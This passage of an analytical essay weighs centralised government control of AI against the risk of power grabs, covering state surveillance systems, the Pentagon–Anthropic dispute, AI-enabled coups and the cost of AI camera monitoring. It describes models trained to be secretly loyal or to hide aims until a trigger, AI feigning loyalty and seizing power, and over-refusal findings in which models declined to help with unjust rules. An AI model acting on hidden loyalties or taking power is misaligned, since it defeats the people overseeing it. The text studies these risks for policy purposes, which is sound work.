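| SlimmeCheck, Amsterdam | Looked for possible welfare fraud | No | The city dropped it after bias audits |
| Lavender, Israel (used in Gaza) | Recommends people as military targets | Yes | Reportedly no longer in use |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform, Xinjiang, China | Combines data on residents and flags suspects | Yes | Still spreading |
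| Sfera, Moscow | Recognises the faces of metro passengers | No, officials presented it as a modern way to pay | Still spreading |

Governments gave public safety or law enforcement as their reason in four of the six cases. Three of those four (the American cameras, Lavender and the Xinjiang platform) followed a security crisis, which fits the concern that governments expand their powers when people are frightened.

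However, the stated reasons for introducing the systems were a poor guide to how governments used them. Officials introduced Sfera to speed up payments, but by 2022 police had used it to detain 141 people over protests. They also arrested former protesters just before public holidays, before any protest had begun. Someone who objected only to systems justified by public safety would have overlooked Sfera.

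Sania and colleagues deliberately chose systems for surveillance, policing or controlling information, and public safety is the obvious reason to give for most of those. Four out of six is therefore not an estimate of how often governments use public safety as an excuse. The study also left features that might prevent abuse to later research. Most importantly, public safety here means using AI to catch criminals and enemies, while AI safety means protecting people from AI. None of the six governments defended its system as a way to prevent an AI catastrophe.

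The study also points to a drawback of dispersing power. Thousands of American towns, businesses and residents' associations run their own Flock cameras, and abuse is harder to stop because nobody is clearly responsible for it. Federal agencies can get round state laws on the data through informal sharing. A government formally abandoned only one of the systems, SlimmeCheck, after developers found that it wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often and auditors examined it for bias. Developers and auditors were able to check that system, and the city was willing to act on the result.

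### Pretext, alarm or bargaining

Observers disagree about whether the officials behind the American and Chinese measures were grabbing power, reacting clumsily to real dangers, or bargaining with companies as governments often do.

| Measure | Danger named | Was it real? | Who gained power? | Could anyone contest it? | Did the government reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon designation | Sabotage by a supplier | Doubtful, since officials retreated from their main claim | Defense Secretary | Yes, in two courts | No, but a court struck down the wider bans |
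| Executive Order 14409 | Hacking with AI | Yes | NSA | Hardly, because the tests are secret | No |
| June export controls | Misuse after a jailbreak | Yes, but its severity is disputed | Commerce Department | Mainly in private talks | Yes, in return for promises |
| NSA request | Broken encryption | Yes, but not immediate | NSA | Companies could refuse, but the public didn't know | Unclear |
| China's 2023 rules | Threats to security and social order | Partly, but they include dissent | Internet regulator | Only in draft | No |

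Michael Gregory, a philosopher who studies the rule of law, argues in *From oversight to coercion* that the Trump administration is redefining safety to mean systems the state can control rather than systems that protect the public. Officials call the old protections "woke", which makes them politically risky to keep, and companies that keep them lose contracts to those that don't. Gregory concludes that under such a government, stronger regulation becomes a tool of coercion.

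The Pentagon case supports much of this. Lin found that the official reason was not the real one, and the claim about backdoor access failed when tested, as one would expect of a pretext. But the pretext was national security, not AI safety. In January Hegseth had titled a section of his AI strategy "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", so it is very unlikely that he was relying on the safety movement's authority.

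Bargaining explains the timing better. Hegseth threatened Anthropic with the designation to win better terms, and the Pentagon kept negotiating after announcing it, telling the company that "we are very close here". But most buyers who can't agree with a supplier go elsewhere. Ordering other companies to boycott the supplier goes far beyond ordinary bargaining, and Lin found that order unlawful, along with other measures.

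Genuine alarm is the best explanation for Executive Order 14409 and the NSA's request. In both cases the danger was specific, outsiders had reason to believe it was real, and the government's response was related to reducing it. The June controls are harder to classify. Officials eased them as they learned more, which is consistent with genuine alarm, but the controls restricted only one company, and the government was already in a bitter dispute with it. If similar flaws existed in other models, as Anthropic said, a consistent policy would have covered those models too.

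The American record gives little support to the specific fear that governments will use AI safety as an excuse to extend their control. Many of the people who extended it had rejected safety arguments. Trump revoked Biden's safety order and cut the period for examining new models. In June 2025 Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a guise for censorship and regulation, and a year later his department reportedly cited national security when it took Fable 5 offline. These officials would have had the same laws available and much the same reasons for acting even if safety advocates had said nothing.

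Critics can reply that the advocates helped to justify closer control, since Anthropic's own warnings about Mythos made the public aware of how well AI could hack. They are partly right, but the ability was real, and keeping quiet about it would have left hospitals and banks less prepared. The company's warnings also made it a target of the government, whose file against Anthropic included a long essay in which Amodei called for firm limits on AI surveillance by democratic governments.

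The state has ended up using some of the language of AI safety for its own purposes. A presidential memorandum of 5 June, as quoted by the Congressional Research Service, calls for military and intelligence AI to be "steerable, and controllable". Any army would want that, and the memorandum also requires the systems to operate lawfully, but an official who wanted a model that never refuses could use the same words.

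The appeals court came closer to the kind of abuse Patel fears. At a hearing in May, Katsas worried that Claude was unpredictable, and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Safety researchers have said similar things about AI models for years. Here the argument helped an official punish a company for keeping limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The same argument applies equally to every frontier model, including those the Pentagon later bought from Anthropic's competitors.

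## Whether AI makes a seizure of power easier, and how to weigh the two risks

The rulers in the historical cases, from Hitler to Yoon, all needed other people to carry out their orders. AI may be able to do much of that work instead. If so, a powerful central government could become more dangerous than we would expect from past governments.

### Rulers need people who can refuse

A president who wants to jail the opposition needs officers to pass on the order, clerks to find the addresses and police to make the arrests. Any of them can refuse, stall or tell a journalist. Suppose a plot needs ten commanders, and each has an 80 per cent chance of going along with it. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten obey is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. If AI systems that always obey replace five of them, the chance rises to 33 per cent, and if they replace nine, to 80 per cent. Real commanders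 watch each other, however, so either refusal or obedience can spread quickly.

Dwarkesh Patel illustrates this brake on rulers with the fall of the Berlin Wall, when, in his telling, East German border guards refused to shoot their fellow citizens. *The Surprising Human Factors Behind the Fall of the Berlin Wall* (Sarotte, 2018) gives a more complicated account. It follows Harald Jäger, the senior officer of the Stasi (East Germany's secret police) on duty at the Bornholmer Street crossing on 9 November 1989. A botched press conference had made it sound as if the border was open, and thousands of people came to see. Jäger made about 30 phone calls that night, mostly to ask for instructions, and his superior kept replying that nothing had changed.

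Eventually Jäger's superior let him send the loudest protesters to the West for good. Some of them were young parents who had only wanted a quick look and had left children asleep at home. Jäger had orders to keep them out, but he let them back in. Shortly before 11.30 pm he phoned his superior to say that he was ending all controls, ignored the superior's objection, and had the gates opened.

Jäger disobeyed orders to keep the border closed, but Sarotte doesn't describe an order to shoot. Jäger himself chose between shooting and opening the gate. Luck played a large part. One of his superiors had just suggested that he was a coward, and he wrongly believed he had cancer. Other Stasi officers later recalled being eager to start "spraying bullets".

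A month earlier in Leipzig, 8,000 members of the security forces, without orders from Berlin to intervene, had pulled back from about 70,000 marchers, according to *9 October in Leipzig*. The historian Rainer Eckert told Deutsche Welle that the police had prepared for 30,000 people and didn't want to shoot their own families and colleagues.

Refusal works only when enough people refuse. In Beijing that spring, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square, but the government jailed him and found other commanders, whose soldiers killed hundreds of people or more. Still, would-be dictators have had to worry about how many people will refuse. An army of drones would remove both problems the Leipzig police had, because a government could build as many as it needed and none would have relatives in the crowd.

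### Three ways AI could help a plotter

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar develop this worry in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*. They consider AI that is better than the best human experts at hacking, weapons design, political strategy and other skills useful for seizing power, and describe three ways it could help a small group, or even one person, do so.

A leader could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that openly put the leader's orders ahead of everything else. This could happen without a conspiracy. A head of state often formally commands the armed forces, so it may seem natural for military robots to obey that person. If engineers train the robots to follow both the law and the president, but nobody decides which comes first, the problem may go unnoticed until the president orders the robots to surround parliament. Governments may also automate in a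 hurry. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that military leaders will conclude that machines should replace human operators, because refusing to adopt a faster and cheaper system may look irresponsible.

Loyalty could also be secret. For example, a chief executive who has replaced most of the company's engineers with obedient AI could tell these systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and each generation could pass the loyalty on. Years later, the army might buy robots that pass every test and obey their officers until the executive tells them to stop. Researchers have already trained models that hide their aims until a trigger appears, though Forethought's team judged in 2025 that such deception was still basic and easy to detect.

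Finally, a few people might have AI far stronger than anyone else's. A president with exclusive access to a superb hacking system could disable some of the army's robots, take over others and use those to impose martial law. Past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the other units stayed out, so soldiers' refusal to take part could stop being a safeguard well before AI had replaced most of them.

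A single national project would increase two of these dangers. No outside developer would understand its systems well enough to check them for secret loyalties, and without competitors the project would have little commercial reason to share its best models. The government would also depend on one supplier, so a single hidden flaw could be present in every system it used. Forethought's team calls the balance complex and accepts that merging projects could slow a race, free up money for safety work and make models harder to steal.

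These are scenarios, and nobody has yet staged a coup with AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the fair objection that concentrated control doesn't by itself lead to catastrophe or permanent disempowerment. Anyone who predicts those outcomes also has to explain why society's ways of correcting abuse would fail. The coup argument's explanation is that AI would replace the strikers, whistleblowers and disobedient soldiers who usually correct abuses. But this explanation is only as strong as the forecast of automation, because a government that still needs human police and power-station workers can lose their support.

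### The proposed safeguards

Forethought's team wants safeguards in place before AI can give plotters meaningful help. The table gives their main proposals and a likely weakness of each.

| Danger | Proposed safeguards | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI loyal to one leader | Train government AI to obey the law. Let no one person command enough military AI for a coup. | A leader may produce a clever legal argument, or use a crisis to demand faster deployment. |
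| Secret loyalty | Give independent auditors access to models and training data. Split development between teams. Buy from several developers. | Auditors with weaker AI than the developer's may miss what it has hidden. |
| Exclusive access | Share capabilities with legislators, auditors and other agencies. Record how insiders use the strongest models. | Sharing hacking or weapons skills widely makes their misuse by others more likely. |

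Some of the detailed proposals are quite practical. A developer can take a digital fingerprint of a finished model and store copies of the fingerprint in several places. Altering the model later would change its fingerprint, so a comparison with the stored copies would reveal the tampering. Large groups of armed robots could require approval from several officers before acting. More speculatively, a country could forbid autonomous weapons from firing on its citizens, which would leave human soldiers to deal with any uprising, as in Leipzig.

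If a country does centralise, the team recommends oversight by the legislature, the courts and ideally allied governments. It also suggests letting several organisations sell access to the project's models, so that the builder doesn't control every use.

The team admits that a determined leader could remove many of these safeguards, but still expects them to help, partly because many people would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity. Some safeguards, such as the terms of a contract between a government and an AI company, also can't be changed without another party's consent. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which began after the team published its proposals, shows how weak that protection can be. Limits in a contract will probably hold only if a law also requires them, or if every serious supplier insists on them.

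### Losing control without a coup

Power could also pass to a small group gradually. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, recorded in December 2025, Rose Hadshar describes a future United States that still holds elections. Party insiders choose the candidates using biased AI systems supplied by technology companies. Most voters have no jobs, so they back whoever offers the best state payments. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and shape what people believe. Nobody has abolished any democratic institutions, and many voters are richer than before.

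Hadshar's explanation is mainly about bargaining power. Workers can strike, and governments depend on their taxes. If AI does nearly all valuable work, a government could live on revenue from the AI industry, much as some autocracies live on oil, and would have less reason to care what citizens want. Wealthy people could also gain power more easily. A billionaire today has to recruit, train and coordinate people, any of whom may refuse. With AI workers, a billionaire could add another million by paying for more computers.

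People might not notice the change in time, because they would rely on AI to sort through large amounts of information, and whoever controlled the sorting could hide a great deal. Officials could lose control too. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) describes how they could still sign the decisions while machines and the companies behind them determine which choices are feasible. For example, a minister might choose freely among three hospital plans drafted by an AI system and never learn of a cheaper one that would have ended the supplier's contract.

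Rapid technological change makes all this worse. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, imagines the past century's discoveries happening ten times faster. At that pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that a decision within twenty-four hours would probably have been much riskier. Courts and legislatures would also have too little time to deliberate if AI accelerated everything except them.

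One objection is that nearly everyone, including most of today's elite, would lose from such a change, so they should unite to stop it. Hadshar replies that events may move too fast, that wars and unemployment may distract people, and that many who could resist may go along because their shares are rising. In an interview with Wiblin, the computer scientist David Duvenaud draws a historical parallel. English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet they mostly missed out on the new wealth. Duvenaud argues that democracy could be short-lived. The parallel also applies to would-be dictators, because a president who expects AI to serve the state may find that the AI's owners control the state.

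Hadshar is much less worried about the AI that existed when she spoke, and said that if progress stopped there, she would expect only the kind of concentration of power seen before in history. She is also sceptical of a Manhattan Project for AI. She and MacAskill prefer something like Intelsat, the international satellite organisation founded in 1964, with a joint body that buys from several competing developers.

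The risk that power will concentrate gradually is a weaker argument against central control than the risk of a coup. Companies could gain power gradually without any government project, so a stronger state might sometimes be the remedy, as long as it still depended on its citizens.

### The price of watching every camera

AI can already replace large numbers of officials in surveillance work. Patel estimated in March 2026 that the US government could analyse footage from every surveillance camera in the country for about $30 billion a year. He assumed that there are 100 million cameras, that each supplies one image every ten seconds, that each image takes 1,000 tokens (the small pieces into which a model divides its input), and that a million tokens cost 10 cents.

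| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Images per camera per year | 3.15 million |
| Tokens per camera per year | 3.15 billion |
| Cost per camera per year | $315 |
| Cost for 100 million cameras | $31.5 billion |

The arithmetic is right, and the number of cameras isn't a serious problem. A court brief by employees of AI companies, quoted in *I want the deal that the US government got*, put the American total at about 70 million in 2018, which would cost $22 billion. ABI Research's *Commercial Video Analytics Market Sizing and Expectations* forecasts 148 million across North America in 2030, which would cost $47 billion at the same price per camera. The interval between images matters far more. One image per second would cost $315 billion, and one per minute about $5 billion.

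Patel also assumes that the price of a given level of AI falls tenfold each year, which would bring the bill to about $3 million by 2030. Epoch AI found that prices had fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the task and the level of performance, though the fastest falls were recent and might not last. But Patel expects the government to use freely available models if companies refuse to help, and *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* found that prices fell significantly less for models with open licences. Even if the price fell only threefold each year, the bill would be about $390 million in 2030. The United States already spends roughly $100 billion a year on intelligence, so money wouldn't be much of an obstacle.

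The estimate leaves out the cost of collecting the images, storing them and acting on them. At one image every ten seconds, 100 million cameras produce 864 billion images a day. If the AI wrongly raised an alarm over one image in a million, officials would have 864,000 false alarms a day to deal with, and for now people still have to follow up on alarms in person.

But a would-be ruler doesn't need to watch every camera. Watching 1 per cent of them, near newspapers, party offices and the homes of judges, would cost about $315 million a year at Patel's original price. The more important assumption is that the government can get the footage, since shops, landlords and homeowners control many of the cameras. A law requiring a warrant for each feed would be a much better barrier than the price of AI.

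### What could replace the old brake

Competition between developers helps most against secret loyalties, because a government can use one company's AI to check another's. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* compares this to counterbalancing, in which rulers divide armed force among rival units so that none can easily stage a coup. It argues that this works for AI only if no single coalition can block every route to recovery. For example, if three seemingly independent developers rent the same data centres, whoever controls those data centres could switch off all three.

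Competition protects much less against a government that simply wants an obedient system. Patel expects rivals to match today's best models within a year, and thinks at least one supplier will then agree to help with surveillance. He therefore wants laws against it, though he thinks companies' refusals can help establish a norm.

The AI itself could refuse an unlawful order. Human soldiers differ, which is why so much depended on who was on duty at Bornholmer Street. Copies of one model are nearly identical, so if the model is trained well, every robot may refuse, which could make AI a far more reliable check than people. If it is trained badly, they may all obey.

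Tests of current models aren't encouraging. *Blind Refusal* (2026) asked 18 model configurations to help people get round rules that were unjust or absurd, came from an illegitimate authority or deserved an exception. The models refused 75.4 per cent of the time. They often discussed what was wrong with the rule but still declined to help. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and Neudert, 2026) drew on more than 2,100 real propaganda operations linked to authoritarian states to test 17 models, and most would assist at least some of the time. Some invented details that made the propaganda more harmful.

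A dictator would welcome officials who enforced bad rules on citizens and also wrote propaganda. But both studies tested chatbots answering users, and a robot soldier would be trained differently. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) found hardly any published work that tested language models against the laws of war, although one team had begun to give them unlawful targeting orders to see whether they refused. The models in *Blind Refusal* could often recognise a bad rule, so better training might teach them to act on that.

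Someone also has to decide what the AI should refuse. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) tests for political bias by changing only the cities and the government mentioned in a request. An auditor could use the same method to check whether a model used by police protects the ruling party more than the opposition.

Refusal also creates a safety problem. Patel points out that "one person's virtue is another person's misalignment", since a system that can refuse a tyrant can also refuse a legitimate president. Part of the answer may be to limit what a refusal involves. People stay in charge if a robot declines to fire and reports the order to a court, but not if it arrests the president. Forethought's team similarly proposes that AI systems alert independent parties when someone asks for help with a coup. Another answer is to keep people in control of dangerous weapons, even when that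 makes the weapons less efficient. This preserves the existing check on power, people's ability to refuse orders, instead of trying to recreate it in software.

AI could also help those who watch the government. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) suggests that AI might improve record-keeping and coordination and reduce corruption, depending largely on whether it assists human overseers or replaces them. An opposition legislator with three staff could use it to read every contract the interior ministry signs. Hadshar wants legislators, judges and investigative journalists to have frontier models for this reason. Patel is less hopeful because he thinks AI will increase whatever power people already have, and the government already controls the police and the army.

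### When centralising would be worth it

AI probably does make a power grab easier, and central control might still be worth the danger if it prevented enough harm from misalignment. Let a catastrophe from misalignment count as 1 and a successful power grab as *b*. Centralising is then worth it only if:

fall in misalignment risk > rise in power-grab risk × *b*

Suppose, for illustration, that centralising cuts the chance of catastrophe from misalignment from 10 to 7 per cent but raises the chance of a power grab from 2 to 4 per cent. The fall is three percentage points and the rise is two, so centralising is worth it if *b* is below 3/2. If the chance of a power grab rises to 6 per cent instead, *b* must be below 3/4.

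| How bad a power grab is | Power grabs rise to 4% | Power grabs rise to 6% |
|---|---|---|
| Half as bad as misalignment (*b* = 0.5) | Better by 2 points | Better by 1 point |
| Equally bad (*b* = 1) | Better by 1 point | Worse by 1 point |
| Twice as bad (*b* = 2) | Worse by 1 point | Worse by 5 points |

Nobody can measure these probabilities well, but the calculation makes it easier to see what people disagree about. If centralising removes a fixed share of misalignment risk (three tenths in the example), the benefit depends on how high that risk is to begin with. Someone who puts it at 80 per cent would expect a fall of 24 points, and would accept a two-point rise in the risk of a power grab even if a power grab were nearly twelve times as bad as misalignment. At 1 per cent, the expected fall is only 0.3 points, and the same rise would be acceptable only if a power grab were less than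 about a seventh as bad.

Centralising may also reduce misalignment risk by less than it appears to. If a rival state speeds up in response, as can happen in the racing model, the risk could stay at 10 per cent or rise, and centralising would then fail the test however mild a dictatorship might be.

The other side of the calculation, the risk of a power grab, depends on how far ahead people look. Someone who thinks only about the present government might expect that risk to rise to 4 per cent, while someone who counts the successor problem over several elections might expect 6 per cent. If *b* is 1, that difference is enough to change the answer.

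One of the two dangers can cause the other, but the sum treats them as separate. A plotter might rely on AI that only pretends to be loyal, and the AI could then seize power for itself. Some power grabs would therefore end in the catastrophe that centralising was supposed to prevent, which is a reason to set *b* higher.

### Would a human dictator be better than an AI takeover?

The value of *b* depends on what each kind of ruler would do. Davidson's rough note *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Forethought, 2025) compares a person who uses AI to take over the world with an AI system that takes over for itself. He leans towards thinking the human would be worse.

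He argues that today's AI models are kinder and more honest than most people. Evolution often rewarded people for being selfish, whereas developers try to reward models for good behaviour and can watch them closely during training. He also thinks an AI capable of taking over would make fewer disastrous mistakes.

But the comparison should be between the people and AIs that would seize power, because most never would. If an AI seized power, its training must have failed badly, and its values could be far stranger than any human's. A person who seized power would probably be more ruthless than most, and people can be vengeful or enjoy cruelty. Davidson thinks an AI might fail to learn obedience and still learn decent aims, so a takeover would be only moderate evidence that its aims were bad.

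His note also gives reasons to doubt this. Developers increasingly train models on automated tasks that reward success rather than kindness, which could produce systems that do little of value with the world. A dictator with unlimited wealth would also have less reason to mistreat people, since most cruelty by rulers helps them gain or keep power.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalled that several people there had earlier reached the opposite conclusion, that a human takeover was probably better on average. One argument for this is that even a terrible dictator would probably want other people to exist, while an AI with strange aims might not. Davidson's argument also relies heavily on how models behave now, when they can't take over, which is weak evidence of how a system that could take over would behave.

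His comparison also covers only takeovers of the whole world, but most power grabs in history affected one country and eventually ended. Suppose that an ordinary dictatorship is a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, that a permanent world dictatorship is one and a half times as bad, and that one power grab in five becomes permanent. The average power grab is then 0.38 times as bad as an AI takeover (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1.5), and centralising passes the test in both examples. If three in five become permanent, the average is 0.94, and centralising passes only in the example where power grabs rise to 4 per cent. So people may disagree more about whether anyone could ever remove a dictator who had an AI army than about how cruel that dictator would be.

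### Where the three positions part

The three positions give different values to the same inputs.

| Position | Fall in misalignment risk from centralising | Rise in power-grab risk | How bad a power grab is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central government should control AI | Large, because competition is the main danger | Small, because law can limit the state | Bad, but people could recover |
| Safety mainly provides a pretext | Small or none, because governments race too | Large, because rulers want the technology | Very bad, and perhaps permanent |
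| Prioritise safety without the heuristic | Moderate, but narrower measures achieve much of it | Moderate to large | Uncertain, so worth avoiding |

Views vary within each group. Someone might think dictatorship is worse than extinction and still favour a national project if they were sure its safeguards would hold.

The last group also changes the comparison. The examples so far compare centralising with doing nothing, but a government could instead require incident reports and outside tests. Suppose these narrower measures cut misalignment risk by two points and raise power-grab risk by only 0.2. In the milder example, centralising cuts misalignment risk by one point more than they do, but raises power-grab risk by 1.8 points more. It is then the better choice only if *b* is below 1/1.8, or about 0.56, compared with 1.5 when the alternative was doing nothing.

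Advocates of central control can answer that reports and tests wouldn't stop a determined developer. If the narrower measures cut misalignment risk by only half a point, centralising is better whenever *b* is below about 1.4. Someone who is unsure whether a dictator would be worse than a misaligned AI might therefore do better to find out how often outside testers catch dangerous models, and how often developers obey when the testers object.
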